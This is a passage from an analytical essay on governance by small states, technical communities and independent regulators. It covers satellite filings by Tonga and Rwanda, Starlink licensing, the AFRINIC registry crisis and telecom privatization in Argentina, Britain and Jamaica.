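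The claim failed. The leading space powers and developing countries away from the equator rejected it (van Fossen, 1999, *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*). None of the eight had a rocket that could reach the orbit, so they could not use the positions on their own or keep others out.

The failure of the equatorial states' claim to geostationary orbit is weaker evidence of exclusion than it seems, because the claim was hard to reconcile with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty and offered nothing to countries such as Nepal or Botswana. Developing countries did better when they acted together in the ITU, where each member state has one vote. Conferences in 1985 and 1988 produced a plan that reserved at least one geostationary position, in certain frequency bands, for every country. States with no launch capability therefore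 had some say in the rules on radio frequencies and orbital positions, but much less in the rules on liability and supervision, which the United States and the Soviet Union had largely settled between them.

### Tonga's orbital positions

In March 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people and no satellites, claimed geostationary positions between Asia and the United States. Van Fossen gives the number as sixteen, while Lyall (2006), in *Small States, Entrepreneurial States and Space*, puts the first notification at thirty-six.

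The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief strategic planner at INTELSAT, the intergovernmental satellite organisation. In the early 1980s his own company obtained American permission for two positions, but the FCC withdrew it in 1985 because the company lacked the capital to use them. Nilson then retired to Tonga and proposed that the kingdom file instead. A sovereign state could claim a position free of charge without showing that it had any money. Only sovereign states could file, as both sides accepted in a later Tongan lawsuit (the judgment is on the legal database PacLII). Tonga's government applied no financial test to Nilson, and he got much further through it than he had through the FCC.

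Tonga appointed a private company, Tongasat, as its exclusive agent. The king's daughter soon held 60 per cent of the shares, and Nilson and another American held the rest. Five INTELSAT members protested that Tonga was hoarding orbital positions to rent them out. In 1991 Tonga settled with the ITU for six positions, and it later added three. Its nine positions made it the sixth-largest holder in the world, behind the United States, Britain, the former Soviet Union, China and Japan.

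Tongasat leased positions to Rimsat, an American venture incorporated on the Caribbean island of Nevis, which filled them with cheap Russian satellites. Customers paid less than half the usual price for capacity. Tongasat had a staff of six, and van Fossen concludes that Tonga had no effective control over the satellites in its positions or the companies running them. Rimsat stopped making monthly payments to its Russian supplier in April 1994, and in September 1995 a Russian organisation took over Rimsat's two remaining satellites and ignored an American court order. About a month later Tongasat signed a cooperation agreement with the new operator.

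Tonga also had difficulty defending the orbital positions it had claimed. An Indonesian company moved a satellite into one of them in 1992, and in 1996 Tonga accused Indonesia of jamming the signals there. The ITU could host talks but had no way to remove a satellite.

Tonga received little of the money Nilson had forecast. Tongasat paid about US$636,000 into a government trust fund in 1994 and US$492,000 in 1995, less than 5 per cent of the early projections. After China put a satellite in a Tongan position in 2006, it paid Tonga US$49.9 million, of which 93 per cent went to Tongasat. Tonga's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government had never approved the transfers (RNZ 2018). The next year the court halted Tongasat's appeal until it put up security for costs, according to RNZ's *Tonga's Supreme Court stays Tongasat appeal until costs paid* (2019). The prime minister and a public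 service union had brought the case. The court therefore did some of the checking that no regulator had done, but it examined only the money and ruled more than a decade after China's satellite arrived.

### Rwanda's 327,000 satellites

Low orbits, a few hundred to about two thousand kilometres up, now attract far more filings than the geostationary ring. A satellite in low orbit moves quickly across the sky, so a company needs hundreds or thousands of them to give continuous service. In autumn 2021 the Rwanda Space Agency filed for two such constellations, totalling 327,320 satellites. Rwanda's first satellite, a small craft that three Rwandan engineers built with a team in Tokyo, had gone up only two years earlier, according to the Rwandan newspaper The New Times. The heads of the African Union's and South Africa's space agencies told Space Intel Report that the filing had surprised them.

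The agency said it wanted to make the country a hub for the African space industry. Within weeks the press had linked the plan to Greg Wyler, the American founder of the satellite company OneWeb, in which Rwanda held a stake. *Wyler behind Rwanda's 300,000 satellite plan* (Forrester, 2021) cited a British newspaper's report that Wyler was masterminding it. Wyler's new company, E-Space, is based in Toulouse. In June 2023 it filed for another 116,640 satellites through France and said its Rwandan filings were still active, according to Advanced Television's *Wyler now involved with 400,000+ satellites* (2023).

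It is unclear why a company in France needed Rwanda to make the filing. Falle, Wright and colleagues suggest in *One million (paper) satellites* that Wyler's earlier ties to the country may explain it, and they do not accuse Rwanda of bad faith. In explaining the filing, Rwanda stressed speed. Its chief strategy officer contrasted the filing with SpaceX's failure to get full American approval for nearly 30,000 satellites, and told Space Intel Report that Rwanda's regulation was "competitive on the global scale".

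The filing itself has caused no harm. In 2022 Rocket Lab launched E-Space's first three test satellites from New Zealand, where the law requires a permit for each payload. Around a dozen countries can put a satellite into orbit, and most have their own space agency or regulator, so the launch state can do some of the checking that a filing state does not. But it checks one launch at a time and does not have to consider whether low orbit has room for another 300,000 satellites.

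### Flags of convenience

Shipping has had a similar problem for much longer. A ship takes the nationality of the state that registers it, and that state must enforce safety and labour rules on board. Owners therefore began to register ships under "flags of convenience", the flags of countries with low fees and lax inspection. To stop this, the 1958 Convention on the High Seas required a "genuine link" between ship and state, and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea set out the flag state's duties in more detail. Accidents continued, although von der Dunk notes that nobody can measure how many the rules prevented.

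Von der Dunk thought in 2012 that space had no flags of convenience yet, and that state liability might well deter states from offering them. Shipowners generally pay for the damage their ships do, but in space the launching state pays, without limit, so a government that licenses carelessly risks public money. The record so far fits this view. Most states without a space office have harmed nobody, and the best-known accidents involved great powers. A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, and an American and a defunct Russian satellite collided in 2009. But most states without a space office also have no space companies, so their record is weak evidence of what would happen if a company moved in. Von der Dunk expected the risk to grow as more states and private operators took part, and he proposed a "genuine link" rule for spacecraft.

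Liability under Article VII comes from launching, so it also does not deter a state that only files for frequencies and positions, the service that Tonga and Rwanda sold or offered. Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reports that companies had also filed through Gibraltar, Papua New Guinea and Bermuda by 2003. In October 2023 SpaceX filed through Tonga for 29,988 satellites, according to de Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*. Speed can attract companies as well as low cost and lax rules. Cummings's *Flagging Out* (2024) identifies the time that national regulators take to approve a filing as a major hurdle for companies, and a small office with one applicant can be quick.

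The ITU tightened its rules in response to speculative filing. From 1997 governments had to name the planned satellite manufacturer and launch provider for some frequency bands, and the ITU began charging for processing. Members rejected fees high enough to discourage filing. A filing also lapses unless the first satellite is in orbit within seven years. In 2019 the ITU added milestones for large constellations in some bands. An operator must launch 10 per cent of its satellites within two years after the seven-year deadline, half within five years and all of them within seven, or lose part of its claim. If these milestones applied to Rwanda's whole filing, about 32,700 satellites would have to be in orbit by 2030, roughly seven times the Starlink fleet in mid-2023.

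These rules remove unused claims slowly, and they have not discouraged new ones. Falle and colleagues counted more than 900,000 satellites filed between the adoption of the milestones and the end of 2022. By November 2025 the total had reached 1.8 million, according to ITU staff cited in *SNIFFLES I* (2026), a paper on satellite interference with radio telescopes. Small states account for only part of this. China and the United States made the most filings in Falle's data, and Chinese organisations filed for about 200,000 more satellites in one month, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit*. A government with plenty of engineers may still file for too many satellites because it wants the orbits for its own industry.

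Lyall argues that the ITU should have refused Tonga more than one orbital position, because its own telecommunications needs could not justify more. He also suggests that small states could share trained staff to license and supervise companies, though he doubts that they would cooperate. Shipping has a more practical remedy. Since 1982, European port authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships, and they can detain unsafe ones whatever flag they fly. Satellites cannot be inspected in port, but their operators need customers on the ground, so governments could pressure those operators through their control of the radio spectrum.

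### Starlink and the host state's licence

Licensing spectrum is the strongest power most host states have over a satellite company. The ITU's rules forbid anyone to run a transmitter, including a satellite internet dish, without a licence from the government of the country it is in. American competitors relied on this power in the 1990s when they asked the FCC to refuse permission for ground stations that would use Tonga's satellites.

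Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, made the power harder to use, because its dish fits in a suitcase. From about 2023, people in several African countries where Starlink was unlicensed bought dishes in countries where it was licensed, such as Nigeria, and used them at home on roaming plans. Ghana's regulator declared the service unlicensed in December 2023 and ordered it to stop. Zimbabwe's regulator threatened users and dealers with prosecution. The Democratic Republic of the Congo banned the equipment in March 2024, and Cameroon ordered it seized at ports the next month.

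Seizing Starlink dishes one by one is as impractical as pulling up soybeans farm by farm, but SpaceX, unlike Monsanto, can locate each unit and switch it off. In April 2024 it warned users outside licensed countries that their service would end, and it enforced the warning unevenly. The bans did more to bring the company into negotiations than to stop unlicensed use. Ghana licensed Starlink and had service by August 2024, Zimbabwe followed in September through a local partner, and the Congolese regulator granted a licence in May 2025. South Africa held out for longer. Its rules require telecommunications licensees to be 30 per cent owned by people from groups that apartheid disadvantaged, which SpaceX would not accept. In December 2025 the communications minister directed the regulator to allow investment programmes instead of share ownership, but Starlink still had no licence there.

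Licensing gives regulators leverage over satellite operators because they can threaten to withdraw a licence. When Starlink nearly doubled its monthly price in Nigeria in 2024 without approval, the regulator objected and the company suspended the increase. Rwanda has used its licences to bargain for coverage. An official named Kwizera told an ITU programme that the country licenses only operators who help close gaps in connectivity, and that satellite terminals had connected rural schools and hospitals that cables and mobile networks had struggled to reach. Both countries did this through telecommunications regulators with the power to refuse, without needing a space agency.

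That power fails where no government controls the ground. In Sudan, both sides in the civil war used unlicensed dishes, but so did aid agencies and civilians who had no other connection, so cutting off service would itself have done harm. The power also fails when the home state will not help. Iran complained to the ITU about unauthorised Starlink terminals, and the board that rules on such disputes sided with Iran and asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for the system, to have the terminals disabled. The terminals kept working.

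The home state may also press other countries to admit its operator. Lesotho granted Starlink a ten-year licence in April 2025, days after the United States announced a 50 per cent tariff on Lesotho's exports. According to an American diplomatic memo later quoted by The Washington Post, Lesotho hoped the licence would show goodwill in trade talks. Its regulator had the legal right to refuse Starlink, but the government had strong economic reasons not to let it.

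## Governance by a technical community: internet names and addresses

Governments file for satellite frequencies, but private non-profit bodies hand out internet addresses to networks. Engineers and network companies write the rules in open meetings, and members accept them by signing a contract. Harding's lesson about patient cooperation comes from this arrangement. AFRINIC, the African address registry, adopted it too, and has been in court since 2021 over a dispute with one member.

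### Contracts in place of statutes

Every network on the internet needs numerical addresses that no other network is using. The older kind, IPv4, is still essential but has only about 3.7 billion usable addresses, and the registries of the developed world ran out of unassigned ones in the early 2010s. By 2021 an IPv4 address sold at auction for US$20 to US$30 (Taipei Times, 2021). The supply of a newer kind, IPv6, is practically unlimited, but some networks still do not support it. Operators must therefore run both systems or, more cheaply, stay with IPv4 and wait for everyone else to move.

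ICANN, a non-profit corporation founded in California in 1998, coordinates internet names and addresses. It decides which name endings, such as .org, exist and which organisation runs each one. It also passes large blocks of addresses to five regional registries: ARIN (the United States, Canada and part of the Caribbean), RIPE NCC (Europe and the Middle East), APNIC (Asia and the Pacific), LACNIC (Latin America) and AFRINIC (Africa). Each registry gives smaller blocks to its members, mostly internet providers, and keeps the public record of who holds which addresses.

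A member signs a service agreement, pays a yearly fee and promises to follow the registry's policies. If it breaks that promise, the registry can end the agreement and reclaim the addresses. The registry's power comes from this contract, not from a statute. Anyone can propose a policy on a public mailing list, and the chairs of the discussion judge whether it has rough consensus. A board elected by the members then ratifies the policy.

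ICANN's procedure for domain names shows that contracts can settle some narrow disputes. Since 1999, anyone who registers a name under .com or a similar ending has had to accept a standard process for trademark complaints. The trademark owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel decides from written submissions. It can only cancel or transfer the name, and the loser can still go to court. Chesterman notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that ICANN's open methods apply to "an exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes" over unique identifiers. AFRINIC's dispute was much wider, because it concerned whether a registry could take back addresses worth more than a hundred million dollars.

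### The American support

The American government kept more formal authority over the internet than Vermeer's account suggests. Until October 2016, ICANN performed its central technical functions under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. In March 2012 the department cancelled the tender for a new contract because no bid, including ICANN's, met its requirements. ICANN bid again and won the contract that July. The arrangement also protected ICANN, since anyone who captured it would have had to deal with the American government.

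In late September 2016 four US states sued to stop the contract from lapsing, and a federal judge in Texas rejected their request on 30 September, the day the contract expired.

ICANN still answers to Californian law. In 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, agreed to sell the body that runs .org to a private equity firm for more than US$1.1 billion. The sale needed ICANN's consent. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, including ICANN, wrote to urge it to refuse, and about two weeks later it did.

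The other American contribution was engineers, whom network companies, equipment makers and universities pay to spend years attending meetings and arguing on mailing lists. These employers sell services that stop working if two networks claim the same address, so they have far more to lose than to gain from a broken register.

### Who can afford to take part

Open participation still requires time and travel, which limits who takes part. A 2021 study by McQuistin and colleagues examined who writes documents for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. North America's share of authors fell from about three-quarters in 2001 to under half in 2020, but Europe and Asia gained nearly all of the difference. Africa and South America supplied very few authors throughout.

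The registries also differ greatly in size. RIPE NCC has roughly 20,000 members, while AFRINIC had fewer than 2,400 in mid-2025, according to the South African internet providers' association, ISPA (2025). Few of AFRINIC's members have usually taken part in its affairs. In one of nine anonymous interviews for *AfriNIC*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, 2026), a senior insider said that only five to ten members typically vote in its elections. That figure seems too low to take literally, but other interviewees also described weak participation, which they blamed on poor internet access in parts of the continent and divisions between English-, French- and Portuguese-speaking members.

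ICANN pays for some newcomers to attend its meetings, and people can join many sessions online. Neither measure covers an engineer's salary during the months of discussion between meetings. Barhoumi and colleagues also cite earlier research that found African technical organisations had put their limited resources into physical connections and neglected legal preparation.

### The missing addresses

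AFRINIC began in 1998, when African professionals who wanted to end the continent's reliance on foreign registries met in Cotonou. ICANN recognised it in 2005. Its members come from all over Africa, but it is legally an ordinary Mauritian company limited by guarantee.

In 2019 Ron Guilmette, a freelance investigator in California, and Jan Vermeulen, a journalist at the South African website MyBroadband, reported that someone had diverted about four million addresses, worth more than US$50 million. According to Innovation Village, 2.3 million came from AFRINIC's pool of unassigned addresses and 1.7 million were "legacy" addresses, which organisations had received before the regional registries existed. Guilmette and Vermeulen accused an engineer who had helped found AFRINIC.

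Spamhaus, an anti-spam group, had begun tracking junk email from one of the blocks in 2013, according to Krebs on Security's *The Great $50M African IP Address Heist* (2019). Innovation Village reports that Guilmette tipped off AFRINIC four years before the FBI drew attention to the anomalies. An outside audit of the register against signed agreements would probably have found the problem much sooner. Instead, a volunteer and a journalist did the checking, with no power to make AFRINIC act.

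### A contract dispute and a frozen bank account

AFRINIC then acted against Cloud Innovation, one of its largest address holders. Between 2013 and 2016 it had issued 6,291,456 addresses to the company, a Seychelles firm controlled by the businessman Lu Heng, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. The addresses were worth between US$126 million and US$189 million at 2021 auction prices. In July 2021 AFRINIC tried to end the company's membership for breach of the service agreement, but Cloud Innovation obtained a court order blocking it.

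AFRINIC argued that the company had broken its contract, and many African engineers saw the addresses as a resource for their own continent. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* links Cloud Innovation to 81 per cent of the AFRINIC addresses that a measurement in 2026 located abroad. Location alone does not prove a breach, which depends on what the agreement and policies required. Lu, in *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC*, argues that a registry should keep accurate records and should not control who owns addresses, where they go or what holders earn from them. Interviewees told Barhoumi and colleagues that gaps in the service agreement and the bylaws gave outsiders room to challenge AFRINIC.

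That July Cloud Innovation also obtained a garnishee order, which makes a bank hold a defendant's money while a claim is pending. John Curran, the head of ARIN, explained in a comment on the Internet Governance Project's *AFRINIC Receivership* (2023) that the court issued the order without first hearing AFRINIC. Cloud Innovation filed at least nine applications for injunctions after AFRINIC took action against it, and the Supreme Court of Mauritius considered whether these filings were an abuse of process.

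The freeze was so damaging because the contract did not send disputes to independent arbitration, AFRINIC had no legal immunity, and it had too little money in reserve to survive a long case with its accounts locked.

ARIN's experience in the United States suggests that arbitration mattered most. Micfo, a hosting company in South Carolina, had used sham companies to obtain about 735,000 addresses. When ARIN investigated, Micfo sued, but the court refused to block the registry, and the rest of the dispute went to arbitration under Micfo's contract (Krebs on Security, 2019). The arbitrator ordered Micfo's side to testify under oath, and its case collapsed. The award let ARIN revoke the addresses and gave it US$350,000 for legal costs (ARIN, *Taking a Hard Line on Fraud*, 2019). Federal prosecutors then charged Micfo's owner, Amir Golestan, who pleaded guilty to 20 counts of wire fraud and was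 sentenced to five years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Charleston County Man Sentenced to 5 Years in Federal Prison*).

ARIN had the easier case because Golestan had invented companies, whereas AFRINIC itself had approved Cloud Innovation's addresses over several years. Still, ARIN kept access to its money while the arbitrator decided.

Legal immunity would have been a riskier remedy, because an insider had allegedly stolen addresses from AFRINIC and members needed to be able to sue it. In a comment below the Internet Governance Project's article, a company owner who had obtained an injunction against AFRINIC accused the registries of wanting a jurisdiction that would let them do as they pleased. Curran denied it.

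### No board, and then no way to elect one

AFRINIC tried to fill vacancies on its board, but lawsuits and allegations of corruption stopped the elections. By 2022 it had too few directors for a quorum. According to ISPA's *AFRINIC crisis meeting presentation* (2025), a court then barred the remaining directors from making any decisions, including appointing a chief executive. The previous chief executive's contract had expired without a succession plan. This left nobody at AFRINIC with the authority to run a board election.

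A rule letting directors stay on as caretakers might have prevented this. Under a similar ICANN rule, the groups that can remove its whole board must first choose an interim one.

On 12 September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver, a court-supervised manager, to preserve AFRINIC and restore its leadership. The receiver's main tasks were to maintain the status quo, elect a board and appoint a chief executive (ICANN, 2023). The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, welcomed the order as proof that private governance by contract could correct itself with a court's help.

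The court kept the registry in operation, and the receiver continued to approve addresses for universities and network operators. But elections were repeatedly delayed. The first deadline, 12 March 2024, passed after a rival faction blocked the vote. ISPA's *AFRINIC Recent developments impacts and risks* (2025) reports that elections were then promised by June 2025, and that a second receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, took over in February 2025 with an April deadline. Dabee eventually scheduled in-person voting for 23 June.

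ICANN tried to intervene five days before the vote. It asked the court to replace the committee that had chosen the candidates, but the judge ruled that ICANN had no standing, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025). Recognizing AFRINIC gave ICANN no legal right to supervise the company. The US Department of Commerce had held such a right over ICANN because the two had a contract.

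On election day, people arrived with more than 800 purported powers of attorney, documents allowing them to vote for other members. Few members usually voted, so that many votes could decide the election. At least one genuine representative came to vote and learned that someone else had already done so, using a power of attorney the member had never given. The chair of the nominations committee suspended the election, members complained to the police, and two days later Dabee annulled the vote. AFRINIC had asked for notarised papers but had no reliable way to check with each member who was authorised to vote for it.

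The rules for the repeat election closed this gap. ISPA's *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) explains that AFRINIC banned proxies, moved all voting online, notified every listed contact when someone claimed to represent a member, and planned to publish all voters' names in advance. In September 2025 members elected a board, with what AFRINIC called unprecedented turnout. AfriSIG's *From crisis to course-correction*, written for an African school of internet governance, credits the operators, engineers and civil society groups who mobilised to defend the registry, which had previously lacked such participation.

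### AFRINIC in late 2026

Cloud Innovation had petitioned to wind up AFRINIC in July 2025, after the annulled vote, arguing that liquidation was the only way to protect the networks it serves. The prime minister of Mauritius responded by putting AFRINIC under investigation as a "declared company", a status that protects a firm from liquidation while an inspector examines it. This was the strongest help AFRINIC received from any state, but it came four years after the freeze and depended on one politician's decision.

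The new board has real but limited authority. In a March 2026 update, AFRINIC put its legal costs at millions of dollars and described court cases challenging the board's election, the receiver's discharge and new address allocations. Cloud Innovation also objected to a review of the bylaws, the documents that most need repair. In August the board named Mike Silber, a South African lawyer and former ICANN director, as chief executive from January 2027. The board needed the receiver's consent for the appointment, according to Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026).

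The parties still disagree about who AFRINIC's members are. Operators that hold addresses are "resource members", who vote in elections. Being listed as a member on the Mauritian company register can carry further rights under company law, including a say in appointing directors. On 11 June 2025 the Supreme Court ordered that Cloud Innovation be added to that register, but on 19 June a judge described it orally as simply a resource member. The register listed Cloud Innovation from 9 October 2026, and the receiver demanded its removal on 29 October (Nkosi, 2026, *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*). In early December Cloud Innovation was still defending the entry (Williams, 2026, *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member*). CircleID, citing a judge familiar with the case, expects the winding-up petition to return to court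 in February 2027.

Africa's internet kept running throughout, so the damage was mostly to AFRINIC's finances, its ability to change policy and its members' confidence. A weak legal system alone does not explain the crisis, since Mauritius has working courts, which ruled both for and against Cloud Innovation. The Internet Governance Project reports that Lu's allies campaigned for votes, and sometimes bought them, at both APNIC and AFRINIC. APNIC, a larger registry based in Australia, kept its board. AFRINIC faced the same pressure with fewer active members, less money and a damaged reputation, and any of these could explain part of the difference.

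### Kenya's exchange point and Brazil's committee

Community governance has worked much better in Kenya, where it dealt with something nobody could sell, an internet exchange point. This is a shared facility where local networks connect directly to one another. Without one, an email between two providers in Nairobi could travel to Europe or America and back by satellite. Kenyan providers opened an exchange in November 2000, but the telecommunications regulator soon closed it after the state telephone company complained. After a year of appeals, the regulator granted a licence, and the exchange reopened in February 2002.

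The economist Michael Kende studied Kenya's internet exchange for the Internet Society in 2012, with Charles Hurpy, and again in 2020. Between the two studies, the share of Kenyan internet traffic that stayed within the region rose from about 30 to 70 per cent, and operators' yearly savings on international links rose from about US$1.5 million to US$6 million. The providers' association needed the government to do little more than permit the exchange and leave it alone. Members who left had no valuable asset to take with them and would only lose their cheap local connections. AFRINIC's members, by contrast, could hold addresses worth millions of dollars, and some had more to gain from weakening the registry than from keeping it working well.

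Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, is a closer comparison because it oversees the assignment of names and addresses within the country. Two ministries created it in 1995. A 2003 presidential decree gave it 21 members, nine from government and twelve from outside. Businesses, civil society groups and researchers choose eleven of those twelve. The committee's operating arm, the non-profit NIC.br, collects about 40 reais a year for each of more than five million names ending in .br, or over 200 million reais a year in total. The fees pay for engineers, security work and a network of exchange points that is among the largest in the world.

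CGI.br therefore has legal recognition, a dependable income and defined groups of voters, all of which AFRINIC lacked. It also has state support. São Paulo's public research foundation ran the .br registry before NIC.br existed, so Brazil already had public money and engineers to build on. State support also carries risk. In 2017, for example, the government opened a consultation on changing the committee's membership without first consulting the committee.

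AFRINIC cannot easily copy Brazil, because it serves more than fifty countries and no single government can recognise or protect it on behalf of the rest. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, has proposed a council of state regulators above the registry. According to an academic interviewed by Barhoumi and colleagues, ICANN signed an agreement to support the alliance's work but backed away from it after criticism. Most of their interviewees preferred the existing model because they feared governments would bring their quarrels into address policy, but several also wanted stronger legal and political backing for it.

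## Independent regulators and restrained governments: telecom liberalization

Kenya's internet exchange needed little from the government except a licence and some restraint. A telephone company needs the same restraint for twenty or thirty years and has far more money at risk. When governments began selling state telephone companies in the 1980s and 1990s, advisers usually told them to create an independent regulator as well. The British and American regulators that served as models worked alongside courts, civil services and political habits that many countries taking this advice lacked.

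### The temptation after the network is built

A company can't easily dig up its telephone lines and use them elsewhere, so economists call the money spent on them sunk. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, explain why sunk costs matter more for utilities than for steel mills, whose equipment is just as hard to reuse. One network can usually serve a town more cheaply than several, so a utility has few competitors. Its customers are also roughly the same people as the voters, so its prices get more political attention than the price of steel, which few voters know.

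Suppose a network costs $100 million to build and $10 million a year to run. A company builds it expecting $25 million a year in revenue, which would leave $15 million a year for investors. Once the network is built, a government facing an election could force prices down until revenue is only $11 million. The company would keep the network running because revenue would still exceed running costs by $1 million a year. Cheaper calls would win the government votes. Investors would lose most of their money even though the government had not seized the network. The company would also stop extending the network, but voters might not notice until after the election.

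Governments can do the same thing less openly, by delaying agreed price rises or demanding unprofitable investments. Azurix, a water company, paid almost $440 million in 1999 for a concession in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires. Azurix said the province then blocked agreed price adjustments and left promised works unbuilt. The company gave up the concession about two years later and eventually won $165 million in international arbitration.

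Investors expect this, so many stay away, and the government ends up owning the network because nobody else will pay for it. Others invest only where they can recover their money quickly, spend as little as possible on maintenance, or insist on very high prices at the start. Borrowing doesn't solve the problem, because lenders who took over a bankrupt company would face the same low prices. Spiller and Tommasi add that private operators in Eastern Europe built mobile networks before fixed ones partly because mobile networks need less sunk capital. Customers also buy some of the equipment themselves, namely the handsets.

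A government that wants private investment in fixed lines therefore has to make a credible commitment, meaning a promise it would find very hard to break. Such a promise depends on courts and procedures that can stop the state from acting.

### Five countries, several kinds of restraint

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines to see how governments commit to their own rules. They distinguished regulatory governance, the mechanisms that limit officials' discretion and settle disputes about those limits, from regulatory incentives, the rules on prices, subsidies, market entry and connections between networks. A well-designed price formula has its intended effect only if governance works, since otherwise the company expects the government to change the formula.

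Their main finding was that very different procedures can produce satisfactory results, as long as something restrains the government from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, long-term private investment does not happen. They also found that a country with unpromising institutions can still make a credible commitment, though it may need inflexible rules. In some countries, public ownership may be the only workable arrangement.

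Chile limited its regulators through detailed legislation. The government that passed the 1982 electricity law did not face a divided legislature, but later governments would, which would make the law hard to undo. In the Philippines, protection for investors was more personal and could disappear at the next election. Spiller and Tommasi cite research finding that utility owners' willingness to invest seemed to depend on whether they were politically aligned with the government of the day.

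Argentina sold its telephone company in 1990 without settling how to limit the government's own power over it. According to Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* (1992), a decree created the new regulator four days before the government chose the winning bidders. The regulator sat inside a ministry, and companies could appeal its decisions only to the executive. The government first promised a 16 per cent return on assets in the licence terms, but dropped the promise within months. In 1991 it also suspended the agreed inflation adjustments.

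The Argentine buyers did well anyway, because the government had raised telephone prices steeply before the sale. They had paid about US$1.25 billion for 60 per cent of the two new companies, which soon reported combined yearly operating profits of about US$700 million, after tax but before interest and depreciation. Customers paid for the missing safeguards through high prices, such as more than a dollar a minute for a call of about 400 kilometres.

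Five countries are too few to prove a general rule, and they differ in many ways besides regulation. Jamaica's experience is more useful than a simple comparison of countries because Jamaica changed its regulatory system several times. It also started with a form of government much like Britain's.

### Britain's price cap

Britain sold a majority of British Telecom (BT) in 1984 and created a regulator, Oftel, with considerable discretion. Oftel capped BT's prices using a formula that lets a company raise its average prices each year by the rate of inflation minus a fixed figure, X. If inflation is 5 per cent and X is 3, prices may rise by 2 per cent. The company keeps any savings beyond that, so it has a reason to cut costs. After a few years the regulator sets a new X.

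Choosing X is difficult. If it is too low, a near-monopoly makes excessive profits, and if it is too high, the regulator takes investors' money in the way described above. Oftel had to forecast costs, demand and technical progress, and much of its information came from BT. Investors also had to believe that it would not raise X to please voters. X rose from 3 at privatization to 7.5 in 1993, which shareholders could easily have mistaken for gradual expropriation. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) attributes most of the tightening to growing competition and to better cost and demand conditions for BT.

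They also asked why anyone had trusted the British government. One party usually controls both the government and Parliament, the constitution gives investors little protection, and judges seldom overturned a regulator's decision. They answered that several weak restraints supported one another. BT's licence set out how the regulator would control its prices, and British courts have a strong tradition of upholding contracts. To change the licence against BT's will, Oftel had to go through other agencies, including the Monopolies and Mergers Commission. Ministers were expected to follow the advice of Oftel's head, whose term was usually longer than theirs.

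Some of the restraints were much older than Oftel. Governments usually published a report before a major change of policy, which slowed them down and gave opponents time to organise. Senior civil servants stayed when governments changed. Spiller and Vogelsang cite an estimate of one political appointee for every forty senior career officials in Britain and one for every five in the United States. The sale had also spread BT's shares widely, so many voters stood to lose from a price squeeze. Repeated Conservative victories may have reassured investors as well, which makes it harder to know how much the institutions achieved by themselves.

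Another country can copy Britain's price formula and office of regulator by passing a statute, but it can't create a trusted civil service or a habit of ministerial restraint that way. Without these, investors have no reason to think the regulator will use its discretion fairly. Britain's design therefore needs administrative strength both inside the regulator, to make good forecasts, and around it, to keep politicians from interfering.

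### Jamaica's licence

Jamaica inherited parliamentary government and the common law from Britain. Its two strong parties alternated in power, and the governing party controlled the legislature. Spiller traces Jamaica's telephone regulation back to 1945, when a private company received a licence to run the domestic network. The licence guaranteed the company a minimum return, the courts enforced it, and the service grew modestly.

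After independence in 1962, Jamaica's government wanted an American-style commission in place of the guarantee. The Jamaica Public Utility Commission, created in 1966, was independent, listened to interest groups and had wide discretion over prices. American utilities could challenge a commission's decisions in court, and the courts had long protected their right to a fair return. Jamaica copied the commission without that protection, and its courts did not intervene.

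The commission once refused the telephone company a price rise that the government supported, so ministers taxed telephone services and paid the company a subsidy of the same amount. By the early 1970s the commission's price limits had led private utilities to stop investing, and in 1975 the state took over the telephone company. Making the regulator independent had removed one source of arbitrary decisions, but the commission could still make arbitrary decisions of its own. Spiller concludes that an independent agency with a vague mandate can bankrupt a company even against the government's wishes.

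Jamaica returned to regulating by contract when it sold its network to the British company Cable & Wireless between 1987 and 1990. The 1988 licences ran for 25 years, and the company could extend them for another 25. They guaranteed an after-tax return of 17.5 to 20 per cent on shareholders' equity, with yearly price changes to keep profits in that range. The government could not disallow the company's investments or challenge its costs, and disputes over the return went to binding arbitration.

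A contract worked better than a statute in Jamaica because the governing party could change a regulatory law if a court ruled that an official had broken it, but could not change a contract without the company's agreement. The final court of appeal was the Privy Council in London, which Jamaican politicians could not control. Arbitrators and this foreign court substituted for the administrative restraints that Britain had at home, and they needed only to compare a few numbers with the company's accounts.

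Investment rose sharply after privatization. Gutiérrez and Berg report in *Telecommunications Liberalization and Regulatory Governance* that the number of telephone lines per person in Jamaica grew by 5.0 per cent a year before privatization and 16.6 per cent a year afterwards. Not all of that increase came from the licence, because growth also rose in Latin American countries that kept their state companies, from an average of 5.1 to 8.7 per cent a year. In Trinidad and Tobago, which privatized in 1990, growth fell from 15 to 5 per cent. Still, Jamaica's growth rose far more than that of the countries that did not privatize, after two decades in which private and then public owners had struggled to expand the network.

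### The price of fixed rules

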